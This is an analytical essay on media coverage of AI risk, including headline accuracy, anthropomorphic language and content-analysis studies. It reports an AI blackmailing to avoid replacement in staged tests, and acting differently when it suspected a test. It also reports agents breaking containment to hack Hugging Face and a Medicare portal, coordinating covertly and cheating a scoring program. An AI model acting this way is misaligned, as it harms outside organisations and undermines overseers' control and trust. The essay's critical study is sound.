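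The variations on the test are more informative than the headline rates. When the test included neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models did not resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs without an explicit instruction not to use personal information as leverage, and still did so in 37% with one. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

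The model blackmailed far less often when it recognised the scenario as a test, which counts against the view that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction. If it had been performing for the researchers, it should have blackmailed more often in those runs. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not control in which runs the model called the situation real.

None of these percentages measures how often a chatbot will blackmail its user. That also depends on how often a real assistant has evidence at the same time that someone is about to replace it, that this person has a damaging secret, and that nothing else will help. This combination presumably almost never occurs, and Anthropic said it had seen no such blackmail in real use. The rates are also for 2025 models. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models do not blackmail anyone in this test, but recent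 models often treat the situation as a possible test, which makes these results harder to interpret.

TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported the first test under the headline "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". According to the source, real engineers did not try to switch the model off and it did not threaten them, but someone who read only the headline would infer that both had happened. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", is somewhat better because "if told" hints at an experiment, but it makes the model sound as if it always behaves this way. In TechCrunch's headline for the June study, most AI models resort to blackmail, again without any conditions.

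The article under TechCrunch's first headline did explain that the company was fictional, so the editor had the necessary facts. A headline of about the same length could have been:

*In staged test, Anthropic's new AI model blackmails fictional engineer to avoid replacement*

This headline is still alarming, and should be, because something is wrong with a model that blackmails someone whenever the circumstances are right.

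### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a staged test turned into a real incident. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It had also tried to keep the models off the open internet.

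The agents got onto the internet anyway. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test. They obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work separately, but they found ways to leave one another messages, and began sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and did not pay for the work. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators examined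 the agents' behaviour but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

No human had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. A second stopped because the action went beyond its task, then resumed after another agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The attack was also pointless. According to OpenAI's August report, most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test's scoring program would reject an answer without a genuine solution behind it, but OpenAI's version of the program did not check for this. The company had at first described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions. Greenblatt reports, slightly differently, that the agents most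 often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

Headlines about the breach had to convey that it started in a test and that the damage was real. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes two that did this fairly well. CNBC reported that OpenAI's models "broke out of training environment to hack Hugging Face", which is right except that the agents were in a test, not training. ABC7 reported OpenAI's statement that its technology had "acted on its own" in hacking another company. This is fair as long as readers don't conclude that hacking was the agents' own idea. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but only inside the test.

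The full headline of SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* asked whether a "'rogue' experiment" offered a glimpse of the future. Despite its alarming tone, the headline plays the event down. A reader would assume that the hacking stayed inside a laboratory and that the danger was still to come, but the article reports that agents had hacked a "real-life company".

In August, *Fortune* (2026) ran a headline about agents passing "secret notes" for months before the hack. "Months" is fair, because the first message dates from May 12. "Secret" suggests that the agents were hiding from their makers, which is mostly wrong. Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they did try to hide their cheating from the scoring program. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the information did not reach the people who dealt with the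 security problems in July. "Unauthorised notes" would have been safe wording, though *Fortune* published before either investigation and could not have known all this.

More importantly, the same article reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI had said that its own security team discovered the activity. Its August timeline reconciles the two accounts. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI followed on July 19, and OpenAI connected the two the next day. Some critics therefore object to saying that the models "went rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the company that failed to watch them. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) makes the same objection.

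### The Medicare portal

On September 24, 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government website in June. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) describes the site as a public-facing portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds non-sensitive information, such as spending figures, and the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Albanese said nobody believed "at this stage" that it had accessed personal information, and that investigations were continuing.

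Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then got into the Medicare portal.

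OpenAI had a record of the incident by August 12, after a review of old test and training runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the Australian government at an address for tip-offs from the public. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of address. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or deleted anything.

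Coker's headline is accurate because it includes the word "portal", which SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) leaves out. Most Australians have a Medicare card linked to their medical history, so many would infer from the SBS headline that an AI had got into their records. SBS News corrected this impression in the summary that appears with shared links, where it says the agent is not believed to have accessed personal information, but the headline alone misrepresents what Albanese announced.

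Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) is worse because it attributes the error to someone who said the opposite. In the full headline, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles condemns a breach of the healthcare system, but in the article he calls the delay in reporting the incident unacceptable, describes the impact as relatively minor, and says that the system "has not been in any way compromised".

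The American ABC News headline *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gets the scale right with the word "website". The department is wrong, since a separate agency, Services Australia, runs the portal, but hardly any reader would draw a false conclusion about AI from that.

### Does a test show only what the model was told to do?

A common objection to staged tests is that the results reflect what researchers put into them. The Quanta Magazine essay raises this objection to the TaskRabbit and Apollo tests and concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI systems will trick or destroy people to avoid being shut down, unless people tell them to. Platformer quotes a social media user who wrote, after the Hugging Face breach, that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action".

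Taken literally, the claim that the AI was following instructions is true of some tests and false of others. Apollo's researchers told a chatbot to pursue its goal at any cost. But nobody told GPT-4 to claim poor eyesight or Claude Opus 4 to blackmail the engineer. In some runs, Claude made threats after researchers had told it not to use personal information in that way.

A more careful version of the objection, and one that is harder to answer, is that Claude Opus 4 may have been continuing a story in the obvious way. The researchers gave it a threat, a secret and no other way out, as a crime writer might do with a character, and the model had learned from enormous amounts of fiction. If so, the test measures how well the model recognises a plot, and it might behave quite differently in an ordinary office.

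The reply is that tests exist to find behaviour before it does harm. Car makers crash cars on purpose to learn what would happen to the passengers, and nobody dismisses the results because the crash was staged. In the same way, the blackmail test was meant to find out what a model would do in a bad situation, without waiting for one to arise. It also does not matter much to the victim whether a blackmailing AI means the threat or is acting out a story.

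The comparison with crash tests has a weakness. Engineers know from millions of real accidents how fast cars are going when they crash and what they hit, so they can make their tests resemble real crashes. AI researchers in 2025 had almost no real accidents to copy, so they had to guess which situations mattered. A critic could reasonably say that the situations they chose were melodramatic.

The 2026 incidents are strong evidence against the claim that models do only what their prompts ask. The Medicare case is the clearer example, although Hugging Face suffered far more damage. The agents at Hugging Face had been assigned to hack, so a defender of the claim can say that they attacked the wrong target. The Medicare agent was supposed to look up spending figures, and it broke in without being given permission to do so. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic,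 explains the general point well: the models attacked because developers train them to achieve objectives, and they are going to greater and greater lengths to do so.

Neither incident involved a product as customers use it. Both agents were internal and ran with reduced safeguards and too little supervision. OpenAI later found that the rate at which its model compromised computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. A headline about the Hugging Face breach would have misled readers if it made them afraid of their own chatbot.

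The incidents also don't confirm the most frightening stories about the tests. OpenAI and Greenblatt describe agents that acted to raise their score on a test, and neither account mentions an agent trying to avoid being switched off. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Harari said that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", but nothing in the Hugging Face or Medicare breaches supports that claim. The breaches resemble the video-game boat that went in circles for points much more than they resemble the blackmail test.

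These cases do bear on Mitchell's doubt that a machine would seize resources merely because it is intelligent. According to OpenAI, some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. That is a small, real case of software gathering resources because they help with almost any goal. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the agents had been assigned to gain access in the test and may have been carrying that task too far. The Medicare agent sought access without such an assignment, but as far as investigators have reported, it took only what it could use for its own task.

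## Headlines that say AI wants, lies or goes rogue

Anthropomorphic language ascribes human traits to something that isn't human, as in headlines about an AI that wants to survive, lies to its users or goes rogue. Critics usually argue that news reports often use such language, and that it ascribes mental states AI systems do not have. They say readers therefore misjudge what the systems can do and blame software for things its makers are responsible for, so journalists should avoid it.

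The conclusion sounds like plain good practice, but some of the steps have much better support than others.

### How often news reports do it

*A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written for the privacy group EPIC, quotes headlines that attribute motives to AI, such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself" and "Turns Out, AI Makes Stuff Up to Try to Make Us Happy". A list of striking headlines can't show how common such headlines are.

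Aune, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2025) searched a large collection of texts for mental verbs, such as "thinks" and "knows". They found that news writers used these verbs about AI less often than expected, and in more varied ways. The variety matters because how anthropomorphic a verb is depends on the sentence. "AI needs to feel appreciated" is anthropomorphic, but "AI needs electricity" is no more so than "the fridge needs electricity".

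*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a sentence treats a system or model as human, without relying on a list of verbs. The researchers hid the words for the system or model and had a language model guess which pronoun belonged in the gap. The likelier "he" or "she" was compared with "it", the higher the sentence scored. They scored 13,719 headlines, with their opening lines, from news stories that cited computer science and statistics papers. Headlines scored much higher than the papers' abstracts.

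The two results are compatible because abstracts score low to begin with. In a random sample of sentences that the researchers also checked by hand, the average score meant that "it" was about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. Headlines could score well above that and still mostly treat AI as a thing. The method can also give a high score to a sentence that denies AI a human trait, such as one about how large language models "don't actually think".

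Neither study counted headlines about AI risk separately. None of the eight headlines about Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings attributes a wish or feeling to AI, but in headlines about tests and incidents, models "resort" to blackmail and "go rogue". The first premise may therefore be true of only one of these kinds of story, though this is too few headlines to be sure.

### Whether the words are false

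On September 23, 2026, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, posted a reminder on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." AP told writers to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. It had already given this advice in its first guidance on AI, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, and had also asked journalists to remember that people with their own biases and aims build these systems. In an earlier entry, in AP Stylebook's *AI*, AP also wrote that the systems do not have thoughts or feelings but "can respond in ways that give the ...".

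Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected the objections. All three critics he quotes by name work for AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs clearly think and understand, and that any definition of "think" is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. OpenAI had announced that its models had solved one, a claim Landymore calls controversial. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review describes the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He argued that people use mental words all the time without meaning them literally.

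According to Landymore's headline, the critics were upset because AP had clarified that AIs don't have feelings. A reader would infer that the critics think AIs do have them, but none of the three mentions feelings in the remarks he quotes. Ball defended the words "think" and "understand" but did not mention "feel".

AP had put four different verbs into one sentence. "Feel" is about experience, and most experts agree with AP on whether AI has it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 survey in which about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the typical AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, and a 25% chance that it would by 2034.

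"Think", "want" and "understand" can refer either to experience or to what a system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the second use the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because that is the easiest way to predict it. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by supposing it "wants" to protect its queen than by studying its code. Ball's argument is strong if "think" names an ability, but solving a mathematical problem is no evidence of conscious thought.

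"Goal" and "deceive" work the same way. A system has a goal, in this sense, if it keeps steering towards the same result when circumstances change. It deceives people if it gives them a false belief that helps it get that result. Biologists say that some orchids deceive bees by looking like a female bee, without meaning that the orchids have a plan. GPT-4 is a stronger example of deception than the orchid because it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot, and then told the TaskRabbit worker that it had poor eyesight.

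Freire and colleagues accept mental words as shorthand, provided the writer makes clear that they describe a function and not a mind. They worry that readers will otherwise mistake the function for a mind. A headline rarely has room to make this clear, so editors have good reason to be stricter with headlines than with articles.

"Lies" suggests that a system has the truth available and conceals it. The word is defensible for GPT-4's excuse, but a chatbot that invents a court case may just have produced a plausible answer. "Wants to survive" leads readers to expect AI to resist being switched off wherever it runs, but the evidence comes from staged tests with unusual conditions. "Goes rogue" is the worst of the three because it suggests the system turned against its orders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were pursuing tasks OpenAI had given them, by means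 it had not authorised.

Columbia Journalism Review columnist Anika Collier Navaroli makes fun of "rogue" by applying the vocabulary of AI stories to a young relative. The child got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number, and nobody would call that escaping containment. The comparison makes the word look silly, but it doesn't support AP's wider rule, because the child did want to play a game and did understand how the password worked. Navaroli herself credits them with "a ton of motivation".

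Critics of anthropomorphic language sometimes deny that AI has certain abilities as well as feelings. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji object that developers want people to believe language models can act as agents "in a meaningful way". Their objection was debatable in January 2026. By the end of the year, agents had matched professionals on about 41% of the Remote Labor Index and broken into other organisations' computers, so a writer who avoided the word "agent" would be playing down what AI can do. By contrast, the May edition of the AP Stylebook defined AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advised writers to explain what the agent is for (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*).

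### An experiment that changed only the wording

In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, Davis argues that describing AI in human terms can exaggerate the threat it poses. Experiments with readers can test this claim.

The most thorough test so far is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026). Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans without a background in computer science answered questions about AI before and after reading a seven- or eight-page packet of three articles. The 815 exclude anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

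Four of the packets formed two pairs, one explaining large language models and the other explaining recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Within each pair the content was the same, but one packet used anthropomorphic language and the other avoided it. To avoid it, the researchers replaced verbs that people associate with humans, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also rewrote sentences so that the AI was a tool someone uses instead of the one acting. Where one packet states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other states that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

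The fifth packet, which 97 participants read, covered the dangers of AI. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests. Its purpose was to check that a single reading session could change anyone's answers at all.

Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was for various harms. They also said whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. These questions produced 13 outcomes.

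Hou and colleagues analysed them with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. A factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means that the results are ten times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does. A factor near 1 means that the data don't favour either hypothesis. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

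The table shows how many of the 13 outcomes fell on each side when the researchers compared the anthropomorphic packets with their plain twins.

| Packets compared | Evidence for no effect | Inconclusive | Evidence for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both technologies together | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Language models only | 7 | 5 | 1 (weak) |
| Recommendation systems only | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The one weak effect was on whether people think AI will be as good as human teachers. Overall, the results are good evidence against a large immediate effect of anthropomorphic language. They are weaker evidence about the beliefs that matter most in news about AI risk, because the results on loss of control and on the AI's own responsibility were inconclusive for language models alone. The evidence of no effect on those two beliefs depends on including recommendation systems, which few people fear will take over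 the world.

The packet on dangers did change some answers. Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society (the Bayes factor for a change was 147,324) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). There was evidence of little or no change in how responsible they held users and developers, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers.

The result for loss of control was inconclusive, although the packet was largely about that. This may be because participants saw different, more extreme statements after reading, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell in all five groups. The questions on safety testing also changed, which may explain some of the lost confidence. The question about society was identical both times, so that result is the most trustworthy.

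Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. They may well be right, but the packet on dangers doesn't separate the two, because they left its wording unchanged, including the anthropomorphic parts. A better test would be to rewrite it in plain language and see whether it still alarmed people.

Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the anthropomorphic phrases they used. People who had read about dangers used more of these phrases after reading than before. The researchers call this strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of 2.671, but their next paragraph calls a factor of 2.893 weak. Both seem weak. The anthropomorphic packet on language models had no such effect, with a Bayes factor of about 18 in favour of no difference.

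The study tested online participants, who were younger than the general population, in a single session. It might have missed a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading the news. The four matched packets were also neutral explainers, so the study didn't compare two versions of a story about an AI that had done something alarming.

### When machine-like words flatter

The first of two German experiments by Silva Luna and colleagues shows that mechanical wording is not always neutral. In it, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Each version of the article stressed either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. Participants then rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale.

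The table gives the estimated difference in trust compared with the plain risk article, for someone with average experience of AI and average attitudes to it.

| | No added description | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk article | 0 (baseline) | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress article | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

The plain risk article differed from the others. Stressing progress raised trust only when the article did not also call the chatbot warm or precise, and calling it precise raised trust only when the article stressed risk. The gain of 0.28 from human-like wording was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

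This result challenges the hope that machine-like language will stop readers from trusting AI too much. Silva Luna and colleagues attribute it to the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that leads people to expect machines to be systematic and accurate. However, "precise" and "objective" are words of praise, and critics of anthropomorphic language do not ask journalists to praise AI.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that again stressed either progress or risk, then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Half chatted with "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm manner, and the rest with "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and kept to the facts. People felt more personally connected to Kai, by 0.54 points, but didn't trust it more overall. The article's emphasis had no direct effect on trust in the bot. The risk article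 made people more afraid, and more fearful people trusted the bot less, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points.

Both experiments measured first impressions, straight after a short text or chat. Before analysing any data, the researchers loosened their rule for excluding people who repeatedly gave the same answer, because the original rule would have removed about three-quarters of the sample. In both experiments, people's existing attitudes, knowledge and use of AI were the most consistent predictor of trust.

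### Who gets the blame

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that saying a system "decided" something blurs responsibility, and that naming the company that set up the model and released it despite its known flaws makes responsibility clearer. This argument does not depend on whether anthropomorphic language makes AI more frightening. Brookings advises lawmakers to reserve "decide" for people and institutions. This works well for a bank that uses a scoring program to turn down loans, because someone at the bank chose the program and the cut-off.

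Some experiments support the worry that describing an AI as an agent affects who people hold responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants held an AI more responsible for a work of art when the text described it as an artist than when it described it as an artist's tool. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), participants read about "Dr. AI", which gave dangerous health advice. Describing it as an agent rather than an instrument changed how they divided responsibility between the AI and its creators. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* looks at beliefs rather than wording, and finds that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more.

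Hou and colleagues found nothing similar. The AI system's average place in their ranking moved by less than a tenth of a place in every group. The studies' designs probably contributed to the different results. Hou and colleagues' participants read general explanations of AI and then judged unrelated cases, while Petersen and Almor's read about the harm itself in one wording or the other. News reports of incidents are much more like what Petersen and Almor's participants read, so for those reports the concern about blame deserves more weight than the concern about fear. Even so, readers who blame the AI may not blame the company any less.

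### One incident in three versions

Critics offer advice on wording. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji would replace "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing what people build a system to do and what they use it for, and attributing agency to those people. They admit that the resulting sentences can be longer and a little clunky. According to Columbia Journalism Review, AP wants journalists to report what a system does, how well it works, who makes it and whom it might affect.

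The breach of the Medicare statistics portal shows what different wordings leave out. All three headlines are invented.

| Version | Headline | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Human terms | AI agent goes rogue and hacks Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI ran the agent without the usual safeguards, and the agent was still working on the task it had been given |
| Mechanical terms | Automated process retrieves non-public files from Medicare statistics portal | Whose software it was, and that it had no permission |
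| What the company did | OpenAI breaches Medicare statistics portal and takes 83 days to report it | Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in |

The mechanical version sounds the most neutral but obscures the most, because readers would picture a scheduled download. The third version shows most clearly who is responsible, but readers might think that OpenAI's staff had decided to hack a government website. They would also miss that the software broke in without anyone choosing to have it do so, which is what makes the incident relevant to AI risk.

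Describing the AI as a tool would make this worse. "OpenAI used an agent to break into Medicare portal" follows Bender and Inie's advice to give agency to people, but it is false, because it presents a failure of control as a deliberate attack. The advice suits software that does what its user intends, so it fits badly when the news is that the software did something else.

A better headline would be:

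*OpenAI agent assigned to research health spending broke into Medicare statistics portal*

This headline is still anthropomorphic by Hou and colleagues' definition, because the agent performs the action. But "broke into" describes what happened without attributing a wish or a grudge to the software, and the headline names the company and the task. The missing safeguards and the 83-day delay would have to go in the article's first paragraph.

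## How much coverage is alarming, and what the counts show

To find out what news about AI is usually like, researchers use content analysis, in which they code many headlines or articles by fixed rules and count the results. Most of these studies found that coverage leaned positive, at least until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By contrast, many computer scientists complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots", Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

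### Alarm, hype and inaccuracy

A headline is alarming if it leads readers to expect serious harm. It is hype if it leads them to expect something wonderful, usually with words such as "revolution" or "breakthrough". Some researchers also call exaggerated fear hype, but here the word refers only to inflated hopes, to make the counts easier to follow. A headline is inaccurate if it misrepresents its source, and readers can check this with the six questions.

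A headline can be alarming or inaccurate without being both. In the invented paper on insurance clerks, economists estimated a one-in-four chance that AI agents could take over 30% of the clerks' tasks by 2036. An editor could write any of these four headlines about it.

| | The paper supports it | The paper does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | AI agents could take over 30% of insurance clerks' tasks by 2036, economists warn | AI is wiping out insurance clerks, economists warn |
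| Cheerful | Insurance clerks will probably keep most of their tasks, say economists | Insurance clerks have nothing to fear from AI, say economists |

A headline that hypes AI can also be accurate. "AI will matter more than electricity, says chief executive" is accurate if the executive said so, even if the prediction is foolish.

Researchers sometimes treat alarm as an error. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), a preprint on 67,091 headlines, concludes that AI news contains an "unreasonable level" of negativity and frightening language. But its annotators put "OpenAI aiming to create AI as smart as humans, helped by funds from Microsoft" in the "fear" class because the headline raises social and ethical concerns. The wording is calm, OpenAI does have that aim, and Microsoft did fund it. Anyone frightened by the headline is reacting to the plan itself, so an editor couldn't remove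 the fear without leaving out what OpenAI plans to do.

### Before ChatGPT: mostly positive, mostly business

In 2023, Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of AI coverage. According to Nielsen, most of the studies found that the number of reports had increased strongly, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

In a 2018 study of British news by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, nearly 60% of articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Other researchers have since cited the same study as evidence that British journalists preferred sensational threats to humanity over more urgent dangers. Only the first description comes with a count, though both could be true, since a newspaper can print many stories about product launches and a few about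 threats to humanity.

Germany looked similar. Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz's *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (2022) reports an automated analysis of 4,968 German articles from 2018 to 2021. It sorts the coverage into 25 topics, grouped under headings such as the economy, science and politics, and finds hardly any science fiction.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the most careful study of this period. It examined 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, including whether it gave more weight to AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and their codes generally agreed well.

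Benefits dominated in 46% of the 208 articles and costs in 37%. The positive balance depends entirely on *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied 100 of the articles. In the other two newspapers together, costs dominated in 46% and benefits in 34%.

"Costs" also include much more than dangers. The most common cost, which 53% of the articles mentioned, was that AI did not work well enough. One *New York Times* article described IBM's Watson, once a symbol of AI's promise, as a lesson in "technological hype and hubris". Lowering expectations of AI is almost the opposite of warning that it will become too powerful, but both count as negative. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned fears of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

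About 90% of the articles focused on the present. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticising them as unrealistic. Readers of these newspapers therefore had few chances to confuse present AI with superintelligence.

Vicsek and colleagues also found that benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, such as its developers, but in 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The sources may not have determined the tone, because a journalist who has already decided to write a critical story will look for critics to quote.

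### The months after ChatGPT

By early 2023, there was far more news about AI, and more of it was about danger. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines from January to May 2023, each containing a term such as "AI", "ChatGPT" or "Bard" (Google's chatbot at the time). The monthly count rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

Instead of starting with fixed categories, Roe and Perkins read the headlines and developed six themes from them. The table gives the results.

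| Theme | Headlines | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% | Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk |
| Explanation | 173 | 26% | ChatGPT set for upgrade to turn words into video |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% | The AI doctor that gives you better advice than a GP… |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% | Cleverest chatbot flunks French philosophy exam |
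| Journalists' experiments | 28 | 4% | I made ChatGPT my secretary for a week – here's how it went |
| Humour | 24 | 4% | ChatGPT wrote the 'UK's next Eurovision song' but do you give it 12 points? |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% | Me, myself and AI |

Danger was the most common theme, and headlines about it outnumbered positive ones by almost three to one. It was common across the political spectrum, from 32% of headlines in the left-wing *Guardian* to 47% in the right-wing *Times*.

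The theme covers very different dangers, including both the headline about a quarter of jobs and one about Elon Musk warning of "annihilation". The 37% therefore includes much more than headlines about AI killing everyone, and the study gives no separate figure for extinction. Adding the "negative capabilities" headlines to get a total for bad news (48%) would also be misleading, because a chatbot that fails a philosophy exam is more reassuring than frightening.

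Roe and Perkins call some of the danger headlines sensationalist because they did not think the imminent destruction of society was an accurate assessment of the risk. They were judging the risk from AI, not whether the headlines reported their sources accurately.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) examines 1,682 headlines about AI from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries: Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The number of headlines rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 1,409 in the six months after.

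Sanguinetti and Palomo scored each headline on an "AI anxiety index" from 0 to 10. The index combines nine features, including whether AI is the grammatical agent, whether it does something human, whether the headline asks a question, and whether it mentions a danger such as AI escaping control. Headlines that name no particular person, place or organisation also score higher. To combine the features, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds features that tend to vary together and condenses them into a few scores.

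The average index rose by 10.59% after the launch. It fell by 6.82% in the national newspapers but rose by 61.41% in the regional ones. Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones throughout the year, but by a smaller margin than before.

The regional figure overstates the change at most of the newspapers. Four of the five had increases of between 16% and 59%, all smaller than the increase for the group, probably because the mix of newspapers changed. *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish newspaper with the lowest anxiety score of all ten, published 79 of the roughly 100 regional headlines before ChatGPT, but only about a third of them afterwards. Most of the rest came from newspapers that had barely covered AI before and whose headlines were more anxious. This shift would have raised the regional average even if no newspaper had changed its style.

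A more basic problem is what the index measures. Its nine features are not closely correlated: their reliability score was 0.587, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Sanguinetti and Palomo also treat anxiety as a sign that a headline distorts reality, in particular by presenting AI as autonomous and beyond human control. That assumption was reasonable for the chatbots of 2022, but in 2026 an accurate headline about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would score high on several features, because the software did act without anyone directing it to.

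João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics had assumed, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Journalists at all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but their more persistent message was that AI's impact is unavoidable and its direction uncertain. Researchers who count positive and negative words could easily miss that message.

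### Which risks the news is about

The newest data come from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of which harms the news reports. It used 40 keywords to search for articles from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Paywalls and dead links excluded more than four-fifths of the articles that passed the study's filters, leaving 31,252 with full text, so the sample mostly represents free news.

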